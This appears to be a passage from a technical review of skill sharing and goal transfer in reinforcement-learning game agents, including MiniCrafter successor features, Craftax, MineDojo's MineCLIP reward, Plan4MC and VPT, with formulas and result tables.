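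Another set of experiments used 16 kinds of object, with four shapes in four colours and no fixed order. Training one network to collect all 16 took less experience than training a separate expert for each. The network also learned to collect four kinds that no agent had pursued during training, although not quite as well as the others. It learned these from recordings in which agents had picked them up while pursuing other kinds.

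A stricter test excluded four combinations of shape and colour from the learning updates. Unicorn still collected these objects more often than a random agent, partly because it moved around the room efficiently whatever its goal. It did better when training included eight broader goals, such as collecting anything of a given colour. This is modest evidence of broad generalisation, since each new object combined a familiar shape with a familiar colour, and the goal input specified both.

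### Successor features in a crafting world

Unicorn learned each prerequisite by being rewarded for it. In *Task Relabelling for Multi-task Transfer using Successor Features*, Balla and Perez-Liebana (2022) asked whether an agent could learn to gather before the game gave it any rewards. Their game, MiniCrafter, is a small grid with wood, iron, coal, a crafting table and traps.

Successor features are predictions of how often certain events will happen. MiniCrafter has five such events: picking up each of the three resources, reaching the table and moving into a trap. If $\phi(s_t)$ records which event happens at step $t$, the successor features of action $a$ under policy $\pi$ are

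$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

A goal is then a list of weights $w$, one for each event, and the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose an agent predicts that going left will bring 2 wood and 0.5 iron, and going right 0.5 wood and 1.5 iron. With a weight of 1 on wood and 0 on iron, it goes left. If the weights are swapped, it goes right, without further learning. If both weights are 1, it goes left, because the weighted total is 2.5 on the left and 2 on the right.

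During pre-training, the game gave no rewards. The most successful version of the agent learned five policies, each trained to make a different event happen as often as possible. It used every recording to train all five, much as Unicorn trains every goal from the same experience. When it later received a goal, it compared the predictions for all five policies and took the action with the highest value. Calling this "reward-free" is slightly misleading, because the designers chose the five events and the count of each event effectively served as a reward.

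Balla and Perez-Liebana tested these agents on new goals without further training. In a task where the resource to collect changed from episode to episode, the pre-trained agent scored 53.48, compared with 24.34 for DQN and 34.86 for PPO, two standard reinforcement learning agents that had trained on this task with the goal as an input. When agents lost a point for picking up the wrong resource, the pre-trained agent scored 9.10 and the other two scored about zero, probably because they had learned to avoid every item. DQN and PPO did far better when trained on a single fixed goal. On a task that rewarded only wood and penalised the other resources, they each scored about 61, while the pre-trained agent scored 10.63. None of the pre-trained policies had practised avoiding a resource, which may explain part of the difference.

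Crafting was harder. A staff requires wood, a sword requires wood and iron, and a bow requires all three resources. The agent gets a reward for reaching the table only if it is carrying the right materials. No fixed list of weights can express this, because the value of reaching the table depends on the inventory. When successor-feature agents tried to learn the weights from the crafting rewards, they did much worse than DQN and PPO. In one example, the agent learned a weight of 0.15 on the table, −1 on traps and 0 on all three resources. It had learned that reaching the table sometimes gives a reward, but not that the reward requires wood.

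Balla and Perez-Liebana therefore wrote the weights for crafting by hand. For the staff, they used 0.5 for wood, 1 for the table and −1 for traps. With such weights, the pre-trained agent did better than PPO on the sword and the bow, although it had never practised crafting.

| Agent | Staff | Sword | Bow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, hand-written weights | 16.76 | 15.01 | 12.63 |
| DQN, trained on the task | 15.15 | 6.97 | 6.53 |
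| PPO, trained on the task | 23.85 | 11.21 | 10.46 |

This is a fairly clear case of reuse, since what the agent had learned about collecting wood helped it with three crafting goals that were absent from pre-training. But the agent did not know that a staff requires wood. The researchers supplied the weight of 0.5, which is in effect an instruction to gather. PPO received no such instruction and still achieved the highest score on the staff, so ordinary single-goal training can be enough when the chain is short.

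Fixed weights also make it hard to pass the test of need, because they give the tenth piece of wood the same value as the first. One solution is to redefine the event as reaching the table with the right materials, but then a designer has to anticipate every recipe. In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023), the agent instead learns to change the weights from one state to the next. In a crafting game, such an agent might put a high weight on wood until it had enough, then shift the weight to the table.

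### Single networks in Craftax

In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach two kinds of gemstone in Craftax, a larger grid game with gathering, crafting and combat. They then tested the agents on a third kind that was visible near one of the others. A goal-conditioned value network, the type that Unicorn uses, never reached it, and neither did an agent with successor features. Unicorn could learn about locks because it sometimes walked into one on the way to something else. In this experiment, the new stone was off the paths that the agents took in training, so they couldn't learn about it by walking into it accidentally.

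Carvalho and colleagues solved the problem by having the agent practise in simulation. Their method takes a recorded trip, picks a goal the agent could have reached but was not pursuing, and simulates going there. With this practice, the agent reached the new stone 97.5% of the time. The simulations used a perfect model of the game, which a real agent would have to learn.

In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) trained one network on up to 256 goals in Craftax, with a reward only for achieving the current goal. One goal is to place a furnace, which requires two wood for a crafting table, one wood for a pickaxe and then one stone. An agent that practised only this goal had a final success rate of zero. The same happened with three other difficult goals, including collecting 64 wood. Unicorn's chest expert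 had failed in the same way eight years earlier.

Adding the other goals wasn't enough. The agent still never succeeded at the furnace when it spread its practice almost evenly over them until it made progress on the furnace. It reached 79% when training chose what to practise using a language model's advance judgments about which goals would help with which others. The same method raised success on collecting 64 wood from zero to 17%, with the agent practising smaller amounts first. As with policy sketches, the information about how goals depend on each other came from outside the agent.

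Pappalardo and colleagues also tried a network that can call its own skills. At any point, it can act for 32 steps as if it had a different goal, provided it already achieves that goal at least a third of the time. It is still rewarded only for its original goal, so it has to learn which calls are useful. With the language model's judgments in use, average success across all 256 goals was 31.3%, compared with about 13% for a network that couldn't make such calls. The two networks also differ in other ways, including where the goal enters, so calling may not account for the whole gap. If calling explains much of it, a single network can have a useful skill under one goal and still need a separate mechanism to use it for another, as Unicorn's trouble with the cake also suggests. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports that many Craftax goals were never achieved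 by any of the methods it tested.

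## MineDojo: one language-conditioned agent for twelve tasks

In Craftax, a program can check whether an agent has placed a furnace and reward it for doing so. Many goals in Minecraft, such as building a haunted house, can't be checked this way. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model on videos of people playing the game and used its scores as a reward. They then trained a single network to follow twelve instructions, which makes their agent an early test of sharing skills between goals in Minecraft itself.

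MineDojo combines a Minecraft simulator for agents with more than 3,000 tasks. A program can check success on about half of them, which involve surviving, harvesting materials, fighting monsters or working through the tech tree. Each task sets what the agent starts with, which can change how much it has to gather. For example, getting wool is much easier for an agent that has shears and a sheep nearby than for one that must first find the materials for shears.

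### A reward learned from videos

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube. From these they sampled 640,000 short clips, each with the words spoken at the time, to train a model called MineCLIP. It converts 16 frames of play into a list of numbers $v$, and a sentence into another list $g$. During training, it receives a batch of clips and sentences and has to match them up. The probability it gives to sentence $G$ is

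$$P_G = \frac{\exp(v\cdot g_G/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(v\cdot g_k/\lambda)}$$

where the sum covers all the candidate sentences and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the model favours the best match.

While an agent plays, MineCLIP compares its last 16 frames with its instruction and with some alternatives. For "shear a sheep", the alternatives might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". With $N$ sentences in total, the reward at step $t$ is

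$$r_t = \max\big(P_{G,t} - 1/N,\ 0\big)$$

With four sentences, a random guess would have a probability of 0.25. If MineCLIP gives the instruction a probability of 0.7, the agent receives the difference, 0.45, as its reward, and if it gives 0.2, the agent receives nothing. When the researchers used the raw probability as the reward instead, success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to zero.

When a task involved an object that doesn't move, such as a portal, agents trained on the reward tended to stare at the object without approaching it. For these tasks, the researchers rewarded the change in probability from one step to the next.

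The policy receives the screen image, the instruction, the agent's position and direction, the types of blocks around it, and its last action. MineCLIP's encoders process the image and the instruction, and the image encoder stays fixed while the policy learns. At each step, the agent can turn the camera, move, attack, or use the item it is holding. It has no actions for crafting or managing its inventory.

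Training alternates between PPO, which updates the policy using the reward but limits how far it can move in one update, and self-imitation, in which the agent learns to predict the actions in its own best runs. A run is stored for imitation if it succeeds or if its total reward is well above the average of the stored runs. On tasks with a checkable result, the agent also receives a reward for success. Agents trained with only that reward succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on the four animal tasks.

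Other researchers still use MineCLIP. *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) uses it to reward agents for fighting monsters, while *VLM-AR3L* (2026) reuses only its image encoder. STEVE-1 also builds on MineCLIP.

### One agent or three

Fan and colleagues divided their twelve tasks into three groups of four and trained one agent on each group. They then trained a single agent on all twelve. The table gives each agent's average success rate over three training runs.

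| Task | Agent starts with | Group agent | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | bucket | 64.5% | 91.5% |
| Hunt a cow | sword | 83.5% | 46.8% |
| Shear a sheep | shears | 12.1% | 73.5% |
| Hunt a sheep | sword | 8.1% | 27.0% |
| Fight a spider | sword, shield, armour | 80.5% | 72.1% |
| Fight a zombie | sword, shield, armour | 47.3% | 27.1% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | sword, shield, armour | 1.6% | 6.5% |
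| Fight an enderman | sword, shield, armour | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Find a portal | no special items | 37.4% | 99.1% |
| Find an ocean | no special items | 33.4% | 95.1% |
| Dig a hole | shovel | 91.6% | 85.8% |
| Lay carpet | carpets | 97.6% | 96.5% |

The single agent did better on six tasks, worse on four and about the same on two. It averaged 60%, against 46% for the group agents, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Fan and colleagues describe their test as paired, meaning it compares the two results for each task, but their p-value matches an unpaired test on the published averages. A paired test gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is also not significant.

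Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to sharing, because the training method changed too. The group agents learned by trial and error as well as self-imitation, while the single agent learned only by imitating successful runs from the earlier training. This could matter a lot for a task like finding an ocean, where the group agents averaged 33.4% with a spread of 45.6 points between training runs, so some runs probably learned the task well and others hardly at all. An agent that imitates only successes can copy the good runs without help from the other eleven tasks. The single agent's results varied by at most 3.7 points on any task. To isolate the effect of sharing, the researchers would have needed to train three group agents on the same successful runs.

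The largest gain among the animal tasks, in shearing sheep, may also have little to do with sharing. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained agents on one task at a time with the official version of MineCLIP. Their shearing agents reached 73.2%, almost exactly the single agent's score. The two studies set up the task differently, so the match may be partly luck. But Fan and colleagues' group agent reached 52.3% when they replaced MineCLIP with a handwritten reward, which suggests that its poor result with MineCLIP came largely from the reward.

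The drop in hunting cows looks like interference between goals. Milking and hunting both require the agent to walk up to a cow, but milking then requires the bucket and hunting requires the sword. Success at milking rose as success at hunting fell. Interference between these two tasks can't be the full explanation, though, because the group agent had also trained on both.

### Pigs and spider string

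Fan and colleagues also tested the single agent zero-shot on two instructions it had not seen in training, then fine-tuned it on each new task with the MineCLIP reward. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch with the same reward and amount of practice.

| Task | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a pig | 1.3% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Harvest spider string | 1.6% | 36.5% | 12.5% |

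The earlier training clearly helped. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned transferable knowledge about hunting and collecting resources. The results are equally compatible with the agent having learned only to approach animals and hit them. Six of the twelve training tasks involved killing a creature, and so do both new tasks, since spiders drop string when they die.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments give some support to the narrower reading. They found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is in view, so it does little to teach an agent to get closer. Animals also run away when hit, so a hunter has to keep chasing them. With this reward, agents trained only to hunt pigs succeeded 1.5% of the time. When they trained a version of MineCLIP whose score rises as the target takes up more of the screen, success rose to 30.6% without any practice on other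 animals. An agent that had already learned to chase cows and sheep would need such guidance much less, which would explain most of the gain on pigs without any general knowledge of collecting.

When told to fight a spider, the single agent won 72.1% of the time. When told to harvest spider string, a zero-shot task, it succeeded only 1.6% of the time, although it already had most of the skill it needed. Perhaps the new instruction did not lead it to attack spiders, or perhaps it killed them and left the string on the ground. Counting the spiders it killed would distinguish these explanations. In either case, it failed to use a skill from one goal for another, as Unicorn did with the cake.

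Pigs were a slightly unfair test of zero-shot transfer because training had discouraged the agent from acting on them. They had appeared as distractions in the animal tasks, where an attempt failed if the agent acted on the wrong animal.

Fine-tuning the agent to collect sand or flowers would be a better test of Fan and colleagues' conclusion. If the agent had learned something general about collecting, it should learn these tasks faster than a new agent. Its advantage should be much smaller if it had mainly learned to chase animals.

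None of the twelve tasks requires the agent to collect a material to make something else. Milk and wool are the goals themselves, and the researchers supply the bucket and shears. The experiments therefore can't show whether an agent would gather without being told to, or stop once it had enough. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list transferring skills and building plans from reusable parts as separate properties of an agent that learns continually, and Fan and colleagues' results are evidence only about transfer.

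MineDojo contains tasks that depend on gathering, and later work has used them. *You Live More Than Once* (2026), for example, tests code-writing agents on its harvesting and tech-tree tasks. But Fan and colleagues' own training method does poorly on such tasks. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Plan4MC, tested that method with a separate agent for each task and with the crafting steps automated. Average success was 17.1% on tasks involving animals, but only 0.3% on tasks that began with cutting trees and zero on tasks that required iron ore.

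### When goals look alike on screen

Imitation can avoid this difficulty, but it can also produce a policy whose actions depend little on its goal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in the MineDojo simulator in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*. A robot's surroundings often reveal its task, as they did in *ReSteer*, but when a Minecraft agent sees a field with trees and sheep, its task could involve either.

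Cai and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two goals, collecting logs and hunting sheep. In one version, the agent pursued both goals on ordinary plains, while in the other it hunted sheep on snowy plains, where the terrain is similar but looks different. The tasks were about equally difficult in both versions, yet policies trained by imitation did much worse when the two goals shared a landscape. When the landscapes differed, a policy could choose the right behaviour by recognising the snow, without using its goal input.

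The recordings came from VPT, which does not take a goal as input. The researchers let it play, kept the episodes in which it happened to achieve one of their goals, and labelled each with that goal. They then trained networks on these episodes by behavioural cloning, with the goal as an input.

An ordinary network of this type processes the image first and combines the result with the goal afterwards, much as Unicorn does. Cai and colleagues brought the goal into six successive stages of image processing. At each stage $l$, the network computes

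$$x^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat g^{(l)}\big)\odot \hat x^{(l)} + x^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the visual features entering the stage, $\hat x^{(l)}$ is those features after processing, and $\hat g^{(l)}$ is a version of the goal. The function $\sigma$ turns the goal into a weight between 0 and 1 for each type of feature, and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its weight. For example, if one feature responds to bark, the network could give it a weight near 1 when the goal is wood and near 0 when the goal is a sheep.

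They also trained the network to predict how many steps remained until it reached its goal. The policy receives this prediction, minus a small constant, as an extra input. Subtracting the constant encourages the policy to choose actions that finish the task quickly. The table gives average success rates in three landscapes, each with its own set of goals.

| Network | Plains | Flat land | Forest |
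|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Goal in every stage | 32% | 36% | 19% |
| Step prediction | 31% | 31% | 18% |
| Both | 55% | 57% | 30% |

Cai and colleagues also measured precision, the share of an agent's achievements that matched its current goal. The four goals on the plains were to collect wood, kill sheep, kill cows and kill pigs, so a policy that ignored its goal would have an average precision of about 25%. The ordinary network's precision was 23%, and the full network's was 70%. Removing the goal input from the full network lowered its success rate to 25% and its precision to 26%. These results were almost the same as the ordinary network's with the goal, which suggests that the ordinary network had learned to ignore its goal.

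Without a goal input, the policy by default collected wood in 44% of episodes, killed a sheep in roughly 24%, a cow in roughly 24%, and a pig in 11%. Cai and colleagues think it collected wood most often because trees are more common than animals. VPT's habits may also have contributed, since it produced the recordings. The tendency to collect wood did not come from other goals requiring it, since none of the four goals involved using wood and the policy could only move, turn the camera, attack and use an item.

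The full network also transferred reasonably well to a new landscape. After training only on the plains, it killed sheep, cows and pigs on flat land with an average success rate of 58%, compared with 63% for a network trained there. But it had already trained on these goals, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle new materials.

Comparing separate and joint training gives a rough check on whether the goals helped one another. Ordinary networks trained on wood, cows or sheep alone succeeded between 45% and 48% of the time, and training one network on four goals cut success roughly in half. The full network averaged 56% when trained separately on those three goals and 55% when trained jointly on all four. Feeding the goal into the image processing and predicting the remaining steps seem to have removed most of the interference, but there is no sign that practice on one goal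 improved performance on another.

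## Plan4MC: one search skill for every target

In Plan4MC, Yuan and colleagues largely avoided interference between goals in a single network by training separate policies for separate kinds of work. They divided Minecraft tasks into finding a target, handling it, and crafting items from the results. One finding skill serves every target on the surface, from trees to sheep, while each material or animal has its own handling policy. A search over recipes then selects the next skill to run.

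### Why finding needed its own skill

On open plains, an agent that acts at random gets only about 5 blocks from its starting point in 500 steps, but trees are usually more than 20 blocks away. An agent that never reaches a tree gets no reward for chopping one, so reinforcement learning has no successes to learn from.

In a preliminary study, Yuan and colleagues trained agents on five handling skills, with the target either nearby or farther away. They later measured how often the finished system's handling skills succeeded during full tasks, with and without the finding skill. The table gives success rates from both experiments.

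| Skill | Trained with target further away | Trained with target close | Full tasks, with finding skill | Full tasks, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 40% | 99% | 71% | 7% |
| Get wool | 26% | 81% | 26% | 3% |
| Get beef | 4% | 16% | 27% | 3% |
| Get mutton | 4% | 14% | 16% | 2% |
| Get wood | 0% | 44% | 33% | 5% |
| Get cobblestone | not tested | not tested | 26% | 6% |

The effect was largest for wood, which agents never learned to collect unless they started near a tree. For the animal skills, starting close multiplied success by 2.5 to 4. Placing a crafting table or furnace requires no search, and agents did it about equally well with the finding skill (77%) and without it (79%).

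### Searching without a target

The finding skill consists of two policies. The high-level policy receives only the agent's past locations and chooses where to go next. During training, the researchers divided a square 110 blocks wide into 121 cells, and this policy earned one point whenever the agent entered a new cell.

The low-level policy sees the screen and walks to the chosen location. Its reward at each step is

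$$r_t = 10\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + r_{\text{yaw}} + r_{\text{pitch}}$$

where $d_t$ is the remaining distance, and the last two terms encourage the agent to face the way it is going and keep its gaze level. The researchers trained this policy first, on random locations 10 blocks away, and then kept it fixed while they trained the high-level policy. The pair took 1.5 million steps of practice, about a fifth of the total for all of Plan4MC's skills.

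Neither policy receives the name of the target. An agent that needs a log explores until its simulated lidar, which senses nearby blocks and creatures, detects a tree. The low-level policy then receives the tree's position as its next destination. If the agent needs a sheep instead, the only change is what the lidar has to detect.

With policy sketches, several goals shared one way of getting wood. Plan4MC also shares its wood policy between goals, but its finding skill goes further by using one way of searching for several materials. The researchers ensured this by withholding the target from the skill, much as a default policy can't specialise because it doesn't receive the goal. The result shows that a shared search skill can work well enough to be useful, but not that a network would develop one if it received the target.

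Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that searching this way is inefficient. The agent explores the same way for a sheep as for a tree, even if it is standing at the edge of a forest. The method also assumes that targets are spread evenly over the surface, so it can't be used to find underground ores. The researchers trained separate policies to dig down for those and come back up.

The finding skill is also only moderately good at exploring. In 1,000 steps on plains, it moved the agent about 26 blocks from its starting point, compared with 18 blocks for a simple script that ran and jumped forward with random turns.

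Park, Cho and Ahn (2024), in *MrSteve*, tested the skill on a map of 100 by 100 blocks with mountains and a river. In 6,000 steps, it covered only 16% of the map and often revisited places. Replacing the learned policy that chose destinations with a fixed rule, which picked the nearest of the least-visited areas, raised coverage to 32%. Replacing the walking policy with a better one based on VPT raised it to 30%, and making both changes raised it to 84%. This was a hard test for Plan4MC's skill, which had trained only on plains. Even so, the fixed rule chose destinations better than the learned policy did with either walking policy.

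MrSteve also records what the agent has seen and where. If the agent passes a cow while looking for a tree, and a later task requires beef, it can return to the cow without searching again. Tasks can therefore share information about the world as well as a way of moving through it.

### Handling and crafting

The handling policies have separate networks, and their rewards differ. Plan4MC used the MineCLIP reward for milk and wool. To teach agents to kill animals, it added a reward for getting closer and another for landing a hit, worth 90 points if the animal was in the centre of the view and 1 point otherwise. The policies for wood and cobblestone earned 2 points for each step spent within 1.5 blocks of the target and lost 2 points when the lidar detected no target. All the handling policies also received a reward for success.

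Crafting involves no learning. In the MineDojo simulator, a single action makes an item if the agent has the materials and is near any table or furnace the item requires.

At first, the researchers trained most handling skills by using a game command to place the target near the agent. They then retrained six of these skills using the finding skill instead, so the agent had to reach a cow before it could practise milking. Success during training rose from 50% to 82% for milking and from 47% to 71% for cobblestone, but fell from 56% to 25% for wood. Even so, average success on tasks that involved cutting trees rose from 41.7% to 54.3%. It also rose on stone and animal tasks, but fell from 26.7% to 19.7% on iron tasks. One shared skill can therefore help an agent learn several others, though not all of them.

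### From a goal to the next skill

Plan4MC plans tasks using an entry for each skill that lists what the skill uses up, what else it requires and what it produces. Yuan and colleagues gave ChatGPT some examples and had it write the remaining entries before any task began. The entry for crafting a stone pickaxe, for example, lists three cobblestones and two sticks as materials used up and a nearby crafting table as a requirement. The researchers checked the 55 entries against a Minecraft database and corrected six mistakes.

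The entries form a graph of how items depend on one another. The planner starts from the goal and works backwards by depth-first search, which traces one ingredient to its raw materials before moving on to the next. For each ingredient, it plans only for the amount missing from the inventory. If a recipe makes more than the agent needs, the planner counts the surplus towards later steps.

An agent that has nothing and needs a stone pickaxe must start with wood, because it can't mine cobblestone without a wooden pickaxe. The table compares the number of steps in its plan with the number for an agent that already has four sticks, enough for both pickaxes.

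| Part of the plan | Starting with nothing | Starting with four sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Find and chop trees | 8 (4 logs) | 6 (3 logs) |
| Make planks | 4 | 3 |
| Make sticks | 1 | 0 |
| Make and place two crafting tables | 4 | 4 |
| Make the wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Find and mine cobblestone | 6 | 6 |
| Make the stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 21 |

The first plan includes one more log than the recipes require. The planner assumes that the agent leaves its crafting table behind when it goes to mine, and so needs a second one. A table takes four planks and the agent has only three to spare at that point, so it needs another log.

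In the version Yuan and colleagues tested, the agent starts with a wooden pickaxe, and the plan has 16 steps. If the agent also had two sticks in its inventory, the plan would have 12 steps, because the agent would need one log instead of two.

The agent carries out only the first skill in a plan, for a limited number of steps. The planner then reads the updated inventory and makes a new plan. If the agent failed to get a log, the new plan still includes getting one. In one run, the agent failed to get wool for a bed, and the next plan included finding a sheep again.

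### Results on 40 tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on four groups of ten tasks, with 30 attempts at each task. They compared it with a version that had no finding skill, a version in which ChatGPT chose the skills during play, and MineAgent, the training method from MineDojo.

| Task group | Plan4MC | No finding skill | ChatGPT as planner | MineAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees | 41.7% | 18.7% | 26.0% | 0.3% |
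| Mining stone | 29.3% | 9.7% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Mining iron ore | 26.7% | 24.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Animals | 32.0% | 17.0% | 24.7% | 17.1% |

Without the finding skill, the handling policies had to look for their own targets, and success fell by about half or more in every group except iron. The small difference for iron makes sense, because the agent reaches the ore by digging.

Plan4MC needed much less practice than MineAgent because it reused skills across tasks. MineAgent practised for 7 million steps on each task, while Plan4MC used 7 million steps in total to learn all its skills, then combined them to attempt all 40 tasks.

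Much of Plan4MC's success came from the planner. With ChatGPT choosing among the same trained skills, success on the stone tasks fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. ChatGPT did better on the animal tasks, most of which had plans of fewer than ten steps. Replanning also mattered, since a version that planned once and gave up after any failure never completed a stone or iron task. This is unsurprising given that, with a 26% chance of success per attempt, an agent would get three cobblestones in a row less than 2% of the time.

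Several aids made the tasks easier than ordinary Minecraft. Besides lidar and one-action crafting, the agent knew its own location, and cows and sheep started within 30 blocks of it. In the iron tasks, blocks broke ten times faster than normal.

### Who decides to gather

When a user asks Plan4MC for a stone pickaxe, the agent gathers wood without being told to. The planner starts and stops this gathering by following recipes that ChatGPT wrote and the researchers corrected. The trained policies have no part in the decision. The wood policy gets no information about what the wood is for, so it would behave the same way if the goal were a chest.

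The agent's sensitivity to need also comes from the planner, which subtracts what is in the inventory, so an agent that already has enough sticks skips making more. Without the planner, the wood policy might well stay at the trees, because its training rewarded it for being close to them. When the agent collects a fourth log for the stone pickaxe, it does so because of the planner's assumption about crafting tables, so a log count alone could easily mislead an observer about what the agent had learned.

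The finding skill could look for a material the agent had never collected, provided the lidar could detect it and it was on the surface. The handling skills don't extend to new materials. Without its wool policy, for example, the agent could find a sheep but not get the wool. The finding skill comes closest to a general means, because covering new ground helps with almost any target. However, the agent learned to explore because the researchers rewarded exploration directly, and it explores only when the planner calls the skill.

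### Replacing the hand-made division

*BAR* criticises systems like Plan4MC for relying on ready-made skills and human-written rules that tie them to particular tasks. Many later agents still used ready-made skills. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) lists one Minecraft agent with 47 hand-written skills and another with 183, alongside agents whose language models write skills as code. Some other methods, such as the one in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), look for skills in recordings of play.

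*RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses two copies of GPT-4 to divide the work between programs and reinforcement learning. One copy breaks a task into smaller actions and picks out those that a program could perform. The second writes the programs and tests them in the game. Reinforcement learning handles the actions that are too hard to program, such as finding and chopping a tree. The learning agent can also use some of the programs as single actions, which makes exploration easier.

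RL-GPT made a stone pickaxe in 64% of attempts and obtained a diamond in 8%, compared with 17% and 0% for Plan4MC. The gain was much smaller for milking cows, at 85% against 83%. RL-GPT needs less human design, although its prompts still include example programs and planning advice. GPT-4 also supplies the fact that a wooden pickaxe requires a log, which it did not learn by playing.

An agent can also correct its recipes through play. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), the agent revises its dependency graph based on which attempts succeed and which fail. If it wrongly believed that a chest required stone, it could in principle learn to stop collecting stone for chests. Its gathering would then depend partly on its own experience, even though a separate planner still made the decisions.

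*Pre-Training Goal-Based Models for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the recipe search with a trained policy. They trained a low-level policy on recordings of human play, using hindsight relabelling, then grouped similar goals into a limited set. For each new task, a high-level policy learns by reinforcement learning which of these goals to pursue next, and the low-level policy pursues it for 100 steps. No recipe specifies when to collect wood, so the high-level policy has to learn this from the task's rewards.

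The high-level policy also gets some guidance from human play. A second model, trained on the same recordings but without the task as input, predicts which goal a player would pursue next. A KL penalty discourages the policy from straying too far from these predictions.

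## VPT: tree-chopping learned from human play

Recordings of human play can supply the gathering skill as well as hints about which goal to pursue next. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then used reinforcement learning to improve its chances of making a diamond pickaxe. The finished agent has no planner, recipes or goal input, yet it starts its episodes by chopping a tree. It might do this because it needs wood, or because a tree is in view and players usually chop trees.

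VPT plays a harder version of the game than Plan4MC does. It sees only the screen and acts 20 times a second through an ordinary keyboard and mouse, even when dragging items around a crafting menu. An agent already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to get one log. A policy that attacked at random half the time would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

### Learning actions from videos

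Online videos show what happened in a game but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which takes a stretch of video and infers the action at each frame. The model uses both earlier and later frames, which makes this task much easier than predicting what a player will do next. On recordings held back from training, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy.

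The researchers then searched for videos with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", filtered out unsuitable footage and had the model label the 70,000 hours that remained. A second network learned from the labelled videos by behavioural cloning, which minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the inferred action at step $t$, and $o_1,\dots,o_t$ are the frames up to that point. The sum is small when the network gives a high probability to what the players did.

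This formula contains no goal or reward, so the network has to predict the players' actions without knowing their goals, much like a default policy in multi-task training. It can therefore learn to chop trees without learning what each player wanted the wood for.

### Three models called VPT

Baker and colleagues trained several models, and the name "VPT" can refer to any of them. Even OpenAI, in its summary of the work, attributes the diamond pickaxe to fine-tuning "a VPT model" and doesn't mention the intermediate early-game model.

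| Model | Training | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Cloned from 70,000 hours of video | Chops trees, makes planks, and makes 0.19 crafting tables per hour |
| Early-game | Foundation model, further cloned from about 3,000 hours of players starting new worlds | Collects 4.3 times as many logs and makes 2.5 times as many tables as the foundation model |
| Reward-tuned | Early-game model, then reinforcement learning | Makes an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

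The foundation model is far from a competent player, since the contractors made 5.44 crafting tables per hour. It gathers a wide range of things, including flowers, berries and mushrooms, but players gather these too, so this is no evidence that it would look for an unfamiliar material because a goal required it. The early-game model does the same things more often, with no new behaviours. The researchers used a version of the network about half the size for the reinforcement learning experiments to save computing power.

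A fourth model started from the foundation model and trained on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a simple house. It collected seven times as many logs as the foundation model, made 213 times as many crafting tables and also made stone tools. A network trained only on the house recordings did much worse. Skills learned from the general videos therefore helped with both houses and pickaxes, which is some evidence of reuse. But the comparison doesn't isolate chopping from the many other skills in the videos, and the house recordings also showed people collecting wood.

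### A reward for every item

Baker and colleagues chose what to reward by working backwards through the tech tree from a diamond pickaxe, much as Plan4MC's planner works backwards from its goal. Each log earns 1/8 of a point, up to eight logs. The agent needs only five to make every rewarded item, but the researchers thought a player might want a few more for fuel or a spare table. A crafting table earns 1 point and an iron pickaxe 4. Each diamond earns 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8, with no limit on either.

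Reinforcement learning can destroy a skill before the agent has any use for it. The foundation model had seen players smelt iron, for example, but an agent that is still learning to collect wood earns nothing for what it knows about furnaces, and changes to its weights may erase that knowledge. The researchers therefore added a penalty:

$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pt},\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_{pt}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. The frozen copy acts as the default policy.

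The two policies are in the reverse of their order in the multi-task objective, so the penalty grows without limit as the new policy's probability of taking one of the old policy's actions approaches zero. This strongly discourages the agent from abandoning any inherited behaviour completely. The penalty also replaces the usual bonus for acting randomly, so when the agent expects the same reward from all its actions, it does what players tend to do.

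Training starts with $\rho$ at 0.2 and shrinks it by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds, which leaves it at about 0.03. The agent therefore stays close to human habits early on and has more freedom to depart from them later.

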